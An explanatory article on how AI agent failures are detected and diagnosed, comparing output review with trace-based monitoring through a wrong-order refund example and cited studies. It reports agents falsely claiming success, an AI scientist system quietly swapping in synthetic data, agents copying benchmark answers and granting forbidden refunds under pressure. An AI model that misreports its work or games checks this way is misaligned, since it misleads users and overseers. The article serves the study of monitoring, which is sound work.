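# Detecting and diagnosing failures in AI agents through output review and built-in monitoring

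## How agents run, and what counts as a failure

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools that read or change something outside it. Agents browse websites, write and run code, and deal with customers. Because they act, they can send money to the wrong place or delete a file, which can do more damage than a wrong answer in a chat window. Some of these mistakes trigger no alert, and the person who checks the finished work may miss them, or may see that something went wrong without learning why.

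Two broad ways to look for such mistakes are output review and built-in monitoring. Output review means judging an agent's work from its finished product or final message. Built-in monitoring means recording or checking done by the agent's own software while the agent is working. Either can serve detection, which is deciding whether the agent failed, or diagnosis, which is identifying the cause precisely enough to guide a repair.

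### One refund, step by step

A customer asks a shop for a refund on order 4417. The shop's customer-service agent refunds order 4471 instead and replies, "Your refund has been processed."

The language model in this agent only produces text, so it cannot move money itself. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Explaining an agent's mistakes also requires looking at both.

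The scaffold first sends the model the customer's message, the shop's refund policy and descriptions of two tools, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds. The model requests a lookup of the customer's orders, the scaffold carries it out, and the shop's database returns a list that includes both 4417 and 4471. The model's decision, the action and its result make up one step. In the next step, the model chooses order 4471 and requests a refund for it. The payment system correctly returns a success code, because 4471 is a real order that the shop can refund. The model then writes its closing message. Because this message doesn't request another tool, the scaffold stops.

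A run is an agent's whole attempt at a task, from instruction to final output. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, some with subordinate agents working in parallel. The stored record of a run is its trace, which many papers call a trajectory. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), each step of a full trace contains the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action the agent actually took, and the resulting observation. Many real traces omit some of these.

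### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error. Studies of agents keep this causal chain but use "error" more loosely. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2004 definition and then counts misread instructions and incorrect tool calls as errors. In this looser usage, which is more convenient for agents, a fault is something wrong in the system, an error is a wrong step, and a failure is a task left undone or done with harm.

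In the refund run, the error is the call that names order 4471 instead of 4417. The failure is that order 4417 remains unrefunded and the shop has refunded goods the customer meant to keep. An agent that refunded both orders would have completed the task but still failed, because the refund for 4471 would have harmed the shop. Kirgis and colleagues' catalogue of costly actions includes cases where agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

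The fault that caused the failure is still unknown. The lookup service may have attached the wrong number to the item. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls this kind of defect a "silent fault", in which the tool's response looks successful but does not answer the request. Alternatively, the scaffold may have cut the customer's message out of an overlong prompt, leaving the model to pick between two orders. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) lists truncated prompts as a symptom of faults at the interface between an agent's software and the model. These faults include wrong model settings and errors in handling the limit on how much text the model can take in. It is also possible that the lookup and the prompt were both fine and the model mixed up two similar numbers.

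This kind of mix-up is the hardest to fit into the scheme, because nobody can point to a broken line of code. The closest category that Avižienis and colleagues describe is the elusive fault, which engineers cannot systematically trigger. For example, a model might write 4417 on nine attempts and 4471 on the tenth. Huo and colleagues note that developers who see such a result may be unable to tell whether it comes from a real defect or from chance in sampling.

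An agent can make an error and still complete its task. If the model rereads the customer's message before it requests the refund, and corrects the number, the customer never learns of the error. Duan and colleagues measured how often agents correct their own errors, using 1,259 traces of agents that worked in browsers, documents and spreadsheets. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. Of 1,403 errors, the agents repaired 725 without outside help. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. Among runs that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of cases when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. Easy tasks may make both repair and success more likely, so these figures do not prove that repairing errors leads to success.

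Successful runs often contain errors too. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) examined systems in which several agents work together, and used a language model to mark local errors that did not decide the outcome on their own. They found such errors in 75.2% of failed runs and 54.3% of successful ones. In one successful run, an agent's algebra led to an impossible equation, so it dropped the algebra and found the answer with a program. A reviewer who treated every error as a failure would reject more than half of the successful runs in this collection.

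Whether a run failed also depends on the reviewer's standard, which may itself be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed 50 tasks from τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents on serving simulated airline customers, and found flaws in 25 of them: expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions, and mistakes in the database or the grading. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Similarly, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. The refund run is easier to judge because the customer gave a specific number.

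### Silent failures

A crash announces itself, and so does a refusal or a handover to a human colleague. A silent failure is a failed run that raises no error message and ends looking normal. The refund run qualifies: the payment system returned a success code, and the conversation closed politely. It is also what Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a false success, since the agent stated that it had completed the task. (Older engineering texts can mislead here. For Avižienis and colleagues a silent failure is one in which the system delivers nothing at all, and their term for the present sense is "unsignaled failure".)

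The scaffold itself can hide a failure. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a model rejected a setting that the scaffold sent with each request. The scaffold caught the rejection and discarded it. Every task ended after one call to the model, but the evaluation still finished with a plausible-looking log.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in one personal-assistant agent over eight weeks, each of which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks, and nearly all of them kept passing during most of the incidents. In one incident, an error page got into the material the model was summarising, and the model turned it into a confident report of a platform crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 70% of the silent failures were discovered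 because a person looked at what the agent had sent. Wu owns the system and classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and the count includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed. The figures describe how hidden failures were discovered in one system and don't estimate how common such failures are.

### Five questions to ask of a run

Someone who wants to understand the refund run can ask, in this order:

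1. Did it fail? Yes. Order 4417 remains unrefunded.
2. In what way? The agent issued a refund, but on the wrong order.
3. Where did it begin? At the refund request, or at the lookup if the list that came back was wrong.
4. Why? A defective lookup service, a truncated prompt or a confused model would each explain it.
5. What change would prevent it? That depends on the cause: a corrected service, a different rule for shortening prompts, or a check on the order number.

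Detection establishes only whether a run failed. Diagnosis covers the remaining questions, such as how it failed, which are harder to answer from the output alone. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures into reasoning, control flow (such as stopping too early or looping) and action. If an agent refunds order 4471 instead of 4417, this is a reasoning failure if the model chose the wrong order, and an action failure if it chose 4417 but wrote 4471 in the call. The agent's closing message is the same in both cases, so reading it won't reveal which one occurred.

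Localization, or failure attribution, means finding where a failure began. In a long run, an error can surface many steps after it occurs; Huo and colleagues give the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50. Researchers often look for the decisive step, the one that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. As Advani points out, their methods usually start from runs already known to have failed, so even a perfectly accurate method doesn't help with a silent failure that nobody has noticed.

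Developers can sometimes prevent a failure from recurring before they know its cause. A rule that blocks any refund whose order number differs from the one in the customer's message would have stopped this payment, whatever caused the mismatch. But if the lookup service is defective, the rule doesn't repair it, and the same defect could cause errors in later delivery queries or address changes.

### What to examine, and when

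Looking at the trace is a choice about what evidence the checker examines, while watching the agent live is a choice about when to examine it. Discussions of monitoring often treat the two as the same thing. In the refund run, the checker could work with or without the trace, and either during the run or afterward.

| Evidence | After the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | Read the closing message, or look up the refund in the payment database | Hold the closing message and check it before the customer receives it |
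| Recorded process | Read the trace and find the request that names 4471 | Compare the order number in the request with the customer's message before the payment goes out |

The final output includes the outcome as well as the agent's words. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's statement that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the outcome helps only if the check tests the right conditions. Anthropic's example of a refund test requires a verified identity, an amount of at most 100, a confirmation message and a refund with the status "processed". None of these conditions specifies an order number, so a refund of 100 or less on order 4471 could satisfy them all.

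A reviewer can read a trace long after a run, but the scaffold has to record each request and response as they occur. If it stores only the names of the tools, a later reader can see that the agent issued a refund but not what number it used. Running the agent again is a poor substitute, since the model may behave differently the second time. So even a diagnosis made long afterwards depends on recording that was built into the agent beforehand.

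The timing of detection matters most when an agent's actions can cause harm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that track an agent's behaviour in real time and halt it or call in a person. It lists financial transactions among the actions that are hard to undo. If an agent issues a wrong refund, a reviewer who finds it the next morning can apologise and try to recover the money, but only a check during the run, before the payment goes out, can stop it. Holding back the agent's closing message would be too late to stop the payment, though it would spare the customer a false assurance.

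Agents repaired about half of the errors that Duan and colleagues recorded, so a monitor that interrupts at every error will often interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself. Waiting a couple of steps makes sense when the error is a mistyped search, but not when it involves a payment.

### Measuring a detector

A detector may be a person, a program or a judge, meaning a language model that assesses another model's run. Four measures describe how well it works:

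- Recall is the share of failed runs that the detector flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that really failed.
- AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that the detector ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

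Suppose 50 of 1,000 refund runs fail, and a detector flags 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the 950 successful runs. Its recall is 40/50, or 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 95/950, or 10%. Its precision is only 40/135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten flags are false alarms. If 500 of the runs had failed, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have produced 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, a precision of 89%. AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so when failures are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC even though most of its flags are false alarms.

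## What a review of the finished output can and cannot show

In the refund case, a supervisor might review the output by reading the agent's closing message or looking up the refund in the payment database. Anyone who reads only the message is relying on the agent's own account, and Advani found that even judges appear to treat confident closing language as a sign of success. When the agent's task is to write a report or software, the reviewer can read the product or run automated tests on it.

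### The case for judging the output

Output review takes little effort, mainly because there is little to read. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and collected about 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) from language model calls. That averages 115,000 tokens per run, roughly the length of a novel, whereas a closing message is a few lines long.

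Reviewing the output also requires no help from whoever built the agent. A shop that rents its agent from a supplier may never see the prompts or traces, but it can always check its own payment database. The review also covers what matters to the customer, who wants her money back for order 4417 and doesn't care which tools the agent called.

When an output review misses failures, a better output review may be enough to catch them. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives agents real problems from open-source software and tests the code they write. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. Some of these had poor style, but others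 broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and METR's "roughly half" adjusts for this strictness by treating 68% as a perfect score. The tests seldom failed valid changes. The maintainers also reviewed failing changes for 27 of the reported problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. Failing the tests was therefore much stronger evidence of bad work than passing them was of good work. The rejection rate may not hold for current agents, because the agents tested had a single attempt with no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

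Tests can miss security flaws in the same way. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 programming tasks to seven agent systems, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. They searched the 1,030 usable traces for code that passed its functional tests but was insecure. A risk-scoring formula and a program that scans for dangerous code patterns picked out 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170. The agent had left out a protection that the task required in 82 of these, added a new weakness in 52, and written a protection that an attacker could get around in 36.

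One task asked for a repair to code that built a system command from outside input, which lets an attacker slip in commands of their own. The agent added a length check, renamed some variables and left the dangerous call where it was. The tests passed because they tried only harmless inputs. Yet the flaw was there in the delivered code for anyone with the right tool to find, so this is a weakness of the tests and not of the output as evidence. (The researchers picked tasks to turn up many kinds of flaw, so 170 in 1,030 is not an estimate of how common such flaws are.)

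The traces also showed where the flaws began. In another task, a planning agent divided the work into reading a file and formatting a response, but never required that the file come from a safe folder. A programming agent followed the plan, and a reviewing agent approved the result because it worked. Someone with only the finished code could find this flaw but would probably blame the programming agent. Using the traces, Bai and colleagues attributed 31 of the 115 confirmed failures in multi-agent systems to a planner. A better planning prompt might prevent those failures, but a flaw that began with the programming agent needs a different fix.

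### The argument against relying on the output

The general argument against output review is short:

1. Different processes can produce the same output.
2. Some of those processes are failures.
3. Therefore, a reviewer who sees only the output cannot always tell a failure from a success.

Different processes can produce the same output. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent may fix a bug by understanding the code or by copying the fix from the project's version history. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had located the benchmark's answers online, and a copied answer is the same text as one the agent worked out.

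What a review can show depends on what counts as the output. If the output is only the agent's closing message, a correct refund and a wrong one look alike. If it also includes the payment database, a reviewer can tell them apart. This wider review catches more failures but still misses some. Suppose the shop's policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund. An agent that refunds the right order without doing so can leave the same message and payment record as one that followed the policy.

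Whether that second agent failed is more contentious. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave later, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the task or the scaffold changed slightly. In their view, the objection that only outcomes matter, and that reviewers shouldn't dictate how the right customer gets the right refund, confuses evaluation with deployment.

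Their answer is convincing for a developer but less so for a user with a single task. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes a "lucky pass" in which an agent earned a perfect task score but only 0.38 for its process, because it spent several turns on irrelevant searches before finding the answer by chance. A person who needed that answer once has lost only a little time. A company about to give the agent a thousand similar searches should worry that the same approach will fail on some of them. Across the runs in *ClawTrack*, process quality correlated only moderately with success (0.47). *AgentLens* (2026), which studied lucky passes in coding, also found that in roughly half of the failed runs, the agent had followed a reasonable strategy but made one localized error.

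Judging an agent only by outcomes is hardest to defend when a rule protects somebody. The identity check does nothing for an honest customer, but an agent that skips it will eventually pay a fraudster. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such violations in runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. The paper tested three models on the benchmark's airline and retail tasks, and GPT-5 judged each full transcript against six requirements. The requirements covered whether the agent obeyed company policy, described the policy and the data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

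At least one violation turned up in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and up to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. Counting only successes with no detected violation also changed the ranking. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% to 61%), but it succeeded without a detected violation on 16% of tasks, compared with 27% for Kimi. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases themselves and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them.

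These percentages are easy to over-interpret because Cao and colleagues count a misquoted rule as heavily as a forbidden refund, and because reading the flagged cases could not reveal violations that the judge had missed. Many of the violations were in the agents' messages, and τ-bench's scoring didn't test for them. Mistral-Large-3, for example, invented prices and confirmation numbers. A reviewer with the conversation, the policy and the database could catch these without any record of the agent's steps.

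A strict enough standard for the process will flag nearly every run. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) examined 240 runs of business agents. In 175 of them every final number was correct, but 162 of those failed some other check. According to the paper, a flagged run is not necessarily a real defect. When 93% of the runs with correct numbers are flagged, a flag is little help in deciding which ones to investigate.

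The argument that output review cannot detect failures holds only for failures whose outputs match those of successes, and it doesn't establish how common such failures are. A flawed process may also leave faint signs in the output, enough for a careful reviewer to do better than chance.

### An audit with and without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a reviewer loses by seeing only the output. They studied two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which design experiments, write and run the code, and produce a paper. The paper is the output. The researchers looked for four flaws:

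- Inappropriate benchmark selection: choosing easy datasets that make a method look good.
- Data leakage: letting the test data influence training.
- Metric misuse: reporting whichever measure of success is most flattering.
- Post-hoc selection bias: trying many methods on the test data and reporting only the best.

To test whether the systems would show these flaws unprompted, Luo and colleagues invented a classification puzzle that could not have been in any model's training data. In the experiment on data leakage, they flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test set, so that a method without leakage should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. They found no leakage, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth. It had used only part of the data or had made up a dataset, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

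A reader who knew the ceiling could tell from the paper that something was wrong, but would need the code to find out what. One run of Agent Laboratory produced a paper with no such clue, because the reported accuracy of 66% was below the 70% ceiling. The researchers had to look beyond the paper to discover that the system had substituted a synthetic dataset. According to the logs, it did so to make training or prototyping faster.

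Selection bias was even harder to detect from the finished paper, because a paper that presents only the chosen experiment doesn't show how the system chose it. The researchers gave each system sets of five finished experiments and recorded which one it chose to take forward. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards.

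For the audit, the researchers assembled 200 research projects for each flaw, half with the flaw and half without, so guessing would be right half the time. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions on what to look for. It received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
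|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 52.0% | 72.5% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 56.0% | 80.0% | 22.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 44.0% | 73.5% | 29.0% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 27.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor flagged 47.0% of the flawed projects and 44.3% of the sound ones, so its flags were almost no help in telling them apart. With the logs and code, it caught 78.3% of the flawed projects.

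Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built the cases. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they edited the code to mix test data into the training data and altered the logs to match, but they mention no change to the paper. If the paper stayed the same, the auditor had nothing to find in it and was bound to score near 50%. Adding the logs and code raised accuracy by 34.5 points for leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse, compared with 15.0 for benchmark selection and 16.5 for post-hoc selection bias, neither of which the researchers name among the flaws they inserted. The smaller gains are probably a better estimate of how much logs and code help auditors detect flaws that arise naturally.

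The experiment also never tested the logs and the code separately. Leaked test data is visible in the code, while a discarded experiment is more likely to appear in the logs, but the results cannot confirm whether the code or the logs helped detect each flaw. All the figures come from one auditor model, which was told what kind of flaw to look for.

Even the better auditor would be wrong about most of the papers it flagged if flaws were uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 papers had a flaw and its error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag 285 sound papers, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. The auditor could help to choose which papers a person should examine, but an editor should not reject a paper based on a flag alone. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with AI-generated papers.

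### What evaluators have found in traces

Some of the strongest evidence for looking beyond outputs comes from evaluators who found that their own results were wrong. Kapoor and colleagues tested models on τ-bench's airline tasks using an agent from the benchmark's official code repository. The agent shows the model worked examples before each task. After spending about $1,000 on these runs, the team ran an automated search of the traces and found that the examples included actual test tasks. They discarded every result from that agent. Checking more outputs would not have exposed the leak, because a correct answer based on a leaked example looks like any other correct answer. Reading the file of examples would have exposed it, and that requires access to the scaffold but not to a trace.

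Kirgis and colleagues used traces from the same airline benchmark to check its tasks for flaws. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, since both patterns suggest a fault in the test. Two language models then compared each trace with the airline's policy and the expected answer, and the researchers checked every task by hand. This is how they found the 25 flawed tasks described earlier. In one of them, a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

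They then tested how agents handle pushy customers, using 13 valid tasks in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A check of the database could count each of these as a failed task, but a reviewer would have to read the conversation to see that the customer talked the agent into it, which an airline choosing between the two models would want to know.

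One objection to this kind of work is that the language models that read the traces make mistakes too, like the agents they check. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a trace is easier than carrying out a long task, so a model that is an unreliable agent can still read traces competently. Their figures support both the objection and the reply. The manual review found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5 found 92% of those flawed tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, but GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks in total and Claude flagged 33, so about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Claude's were wrong. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, with a separate team at Amazon reaching a different verdict on nine of the 50 tasks.

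Even an accurate reading of a trace may not show why a run failed. Kapoor and colleagues could identify where their agents went wrong, but could not tell whether correcting a given error would have led to success or just exposed the next error. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at each error and rerun the task from there with the error corrected, which they did not have the resources to do.

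## Detecting that a run failed

A detector labels each run as failed or not, but the label is usually a guess. Most detectors give each run a score, such as a judge's estimate of how likely it is that the run failed, and flag every run whose score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. In the refund run, no guess is needed, because anyone can compare the customer's request with the payment database and see whether the shop refunded order 4417. Outside a benchmark, though, there is often no record of what the right outcome would have been.

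### Louder ways to fail

When the agent crashes, refuses the request or reports that it couldn't find the order, the customer knows that she still has no refund. But if it falsely reports success, she believes the matter is settled and may not check again until her bank statement arrives.

An agent's admission of failure is also more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done and delivered. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. A shop could therefore send admitted failures straight to a colleague and check only the runs where the agent says it succeeded.

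Many false claims are about real work that didn't achieve its goal. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the largest category, with 235 claims (69.3%), overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to a different branch from the one its client was waiting on. Developers now check their own models for this behaviour. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores false completion claims in its published safety reports on its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in its report on GPT-5.6.

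### How often failures are false successes

Advani measured false success on two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A program compares the final state of the database with the expected state, so the verdict doesn't depend on what the agent said. Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed.

Advani sorted these failures by searching the closing messages for phrases that claim completion, such as "has been processed", and phrases that admit failure or hand the customer over, such as "I cannot". Advani labeled a run a false success if its message had only the first kind of phrase, an honest failure if it had only the second, and ambiguous if it had both or neither. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and found 91.5% correct.

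The other benchmark, AppWorld, has agents operate simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Tests check the final state of the apps. The agent declares success or failure in a database field, so there is no wording to interpret. Advani excluded runs with no declaration and two agent designs that always declared success when they finished.

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
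|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld, runs with an explicit claim | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | none |

These are shares of failed runs. Across all τ²-bench runs, about 6% were false successes. They made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose long reasoning tended to justify its claim of success instead of checking it. The AppWorld figure comes from GPT-4o and other models of about the same age, so it is a poor guide to current agents.

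### Why judges missed them

Advani gave five judge models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) a sample of τ²-bench runs that included roughly 95 false successes and 105 real ones. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed the task, and say how confident they were. Advani tried five versions of the prompt:

- the full transcript;
- the transcript without the agent's closing message;
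- the transcript with a checklist to work through before answering;
- the customer's requests and the tool activity, with the agent's own words removed;
- the transcript with an instruction to go through it turn by turn.

The best result was an AUROC of 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, and many combinations were close to guessing. Three of the judges also received the task's full specification, including the list of expected actions, and still did no better than 0.63.

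Confident language was part of the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points less likely to have failed than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of the true outcome. Relying on such language is reasonable in general, since an agent that says it failed usually did, but it doesn't help separate false successes from real ones, because agents express the same confidence in both.

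The closing message can't be the whole explanation, because removing it raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that the transcript may not show whether a run succeeded. Success on τ-bench depends on the final state of the database, and a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one. Their judge, Mistral-24B, labeled 99% of runs as failures, and its AUROC of 0.43 was no better than guessing. But missing information doesn't explain everything either, because the full specification helped Advani's judges so little.

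On AppWorld, the best of three judges scored only 0.54, but this score is a poor measure of how well the judges detect failures. The sample contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no successful runs. The judges were prompted to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was always no. A judge that answered no with equal confidence for all 200 runs would have been right every time and still scored 0.5.

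### What simple classifiers learned

Advani also trained classifiers based only on which words and two-word phrases appear in a run. On tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench. They reached 0.95 on AppWorld, where their input was the sequence of app calls. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they had learned from runs in the same setting whose outcomes were known. On AppWorld, for example, agents that falsely claimed success had often read data many times and changed nothing, while agents that admitted failure had often retried an order or a payment. However, the 0.95 measures only how well a classifier separates false claims of success from honest admissions of failure. A shop would need to find false successes among successful runs, and the 0.95 doesn't show that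 the classifier could do that.

The τ²-bench classifiers were also tested on successful runs, but the labels may have made these easier to distinguish from false successes. Every false success contained a completion phrase by definition, while a successful run didn't have to. Advani tested for this by hiding the 30 most useful terms, and the AUROC fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. That is reassuring, but the same tasks could appear in both training and testing, so a classifier could have learned which tasks tend to go wrong.

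Scores fell more, to about 0.69, when classifiers trained on airline runs were tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new setting raised the simplest classifier's score back to between 0.79 and 0.83. A shop would therefore have to find dozens of its own false successes by some other means before it could train a good classifier to find the rest.

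Advani's comparison of a classifier and judges at the same flagging rate favors the classifier. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At that rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only about 22% of the false successes. The AUROCs are a better comparison because this difference doesn't affect them.

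### Newer judges

Newer judges can do much better, especially when they are given more than a conversation. For *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar computer tasks. The researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, so a judge might be given a recording of someone competently doing the wrong task. The refund run has the same kind of flaw, because the agent issued a valid refund but not the one the customer wanted.

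This benchmark scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good recordings and on bad ones, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% on the harder set and 92.6% on the easier one, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.0% and 94.6%. The recordings consist of screenshots and actions by people, so they contain no closing message from an agent that could mislead the judges.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human verdicts on 931 runs of phone tasks. The best judge, which saw up to 48 screenshots per run, agreed with the human verdict 90.9% of the time. Four models that saw only the last screenshot still agreed 80.5% to 85.5% of the time. A phone's screen often shows whether the task is done, whereas a judge reading a chat transcript can't see the shop's database.

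Failures in customer service tasks remain difficult to detect. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed the database check. Running the judge twice would have helped little, because it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the episodes by hand and found 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should not have, for example by cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. GPT-4.1-mini marked all 11 as passes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, still passed six. When it also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but wrongly failed most of the episodes that the agents had handled correctly.

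### Checking the final state

A rule that uses no language model also caught all 11. It checks whether the task called for any change to the database and whether a change occurred. The perfect score is partly a result of how the episodes were selected, because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if it contained an unexpected change. The rule caught 24 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators disagreed with the agent's decision to change or not change the data. Comparing the whole database with the expected result caught 40, and GPT-4.1-mini caught between six and nine, depending on what it was given to read. The rule would also pass the refund run, since the shop expected a refund and the agent issued one. Catching that mistake requires comparing order numbers.

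A judge can also inspect the final state directly. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave two models tools to search the web and examine the files, databases and documents an agent had worked on, then compared them with the same models reading only the record of the run. With the tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. Because the models stayed the same, the gain must come from the tools and the extra work the judges did with them, though the judges still gave many wrong verdicts.

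Independent checks may also explain Advani's telecom result, in which only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% and 47% in the other two domains. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check whether a fault is fixed without relying on the agent. If the agent wrongly says it is fixed, the customer can object before the conversation ends.

This result doesn't prove the explanation, as Advani acknowledges. The 3% represents only 15 runs, and telecom is the only domain of its kind in the study. Its tasks also differ from those in the other domains. An agent troubleshooting a phone may have fewer occasions to say that something "has been processed". A proper test would keep the tasks the same and vary only whether the customer can check the result.

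### Failures in daily use

Unlike a benchmark, the personal assistant that Wu studied had no right answers to check its output against. In four of its 22 silent failures, it turned a fault into believable text, which Wu calls "fail-plausible" behaviour.

The invented crisis at Hugging Face began with one malformed character in text collected from the web. The character cut a request short, and the server replied with an error. A logging function wrote that error to the channel the next program read as data. The model had instructions to look for themes in its material, found a series of error messages, and wrote about a platform in trouble. The most important fix was a single operator that sent log messages to a different channel.

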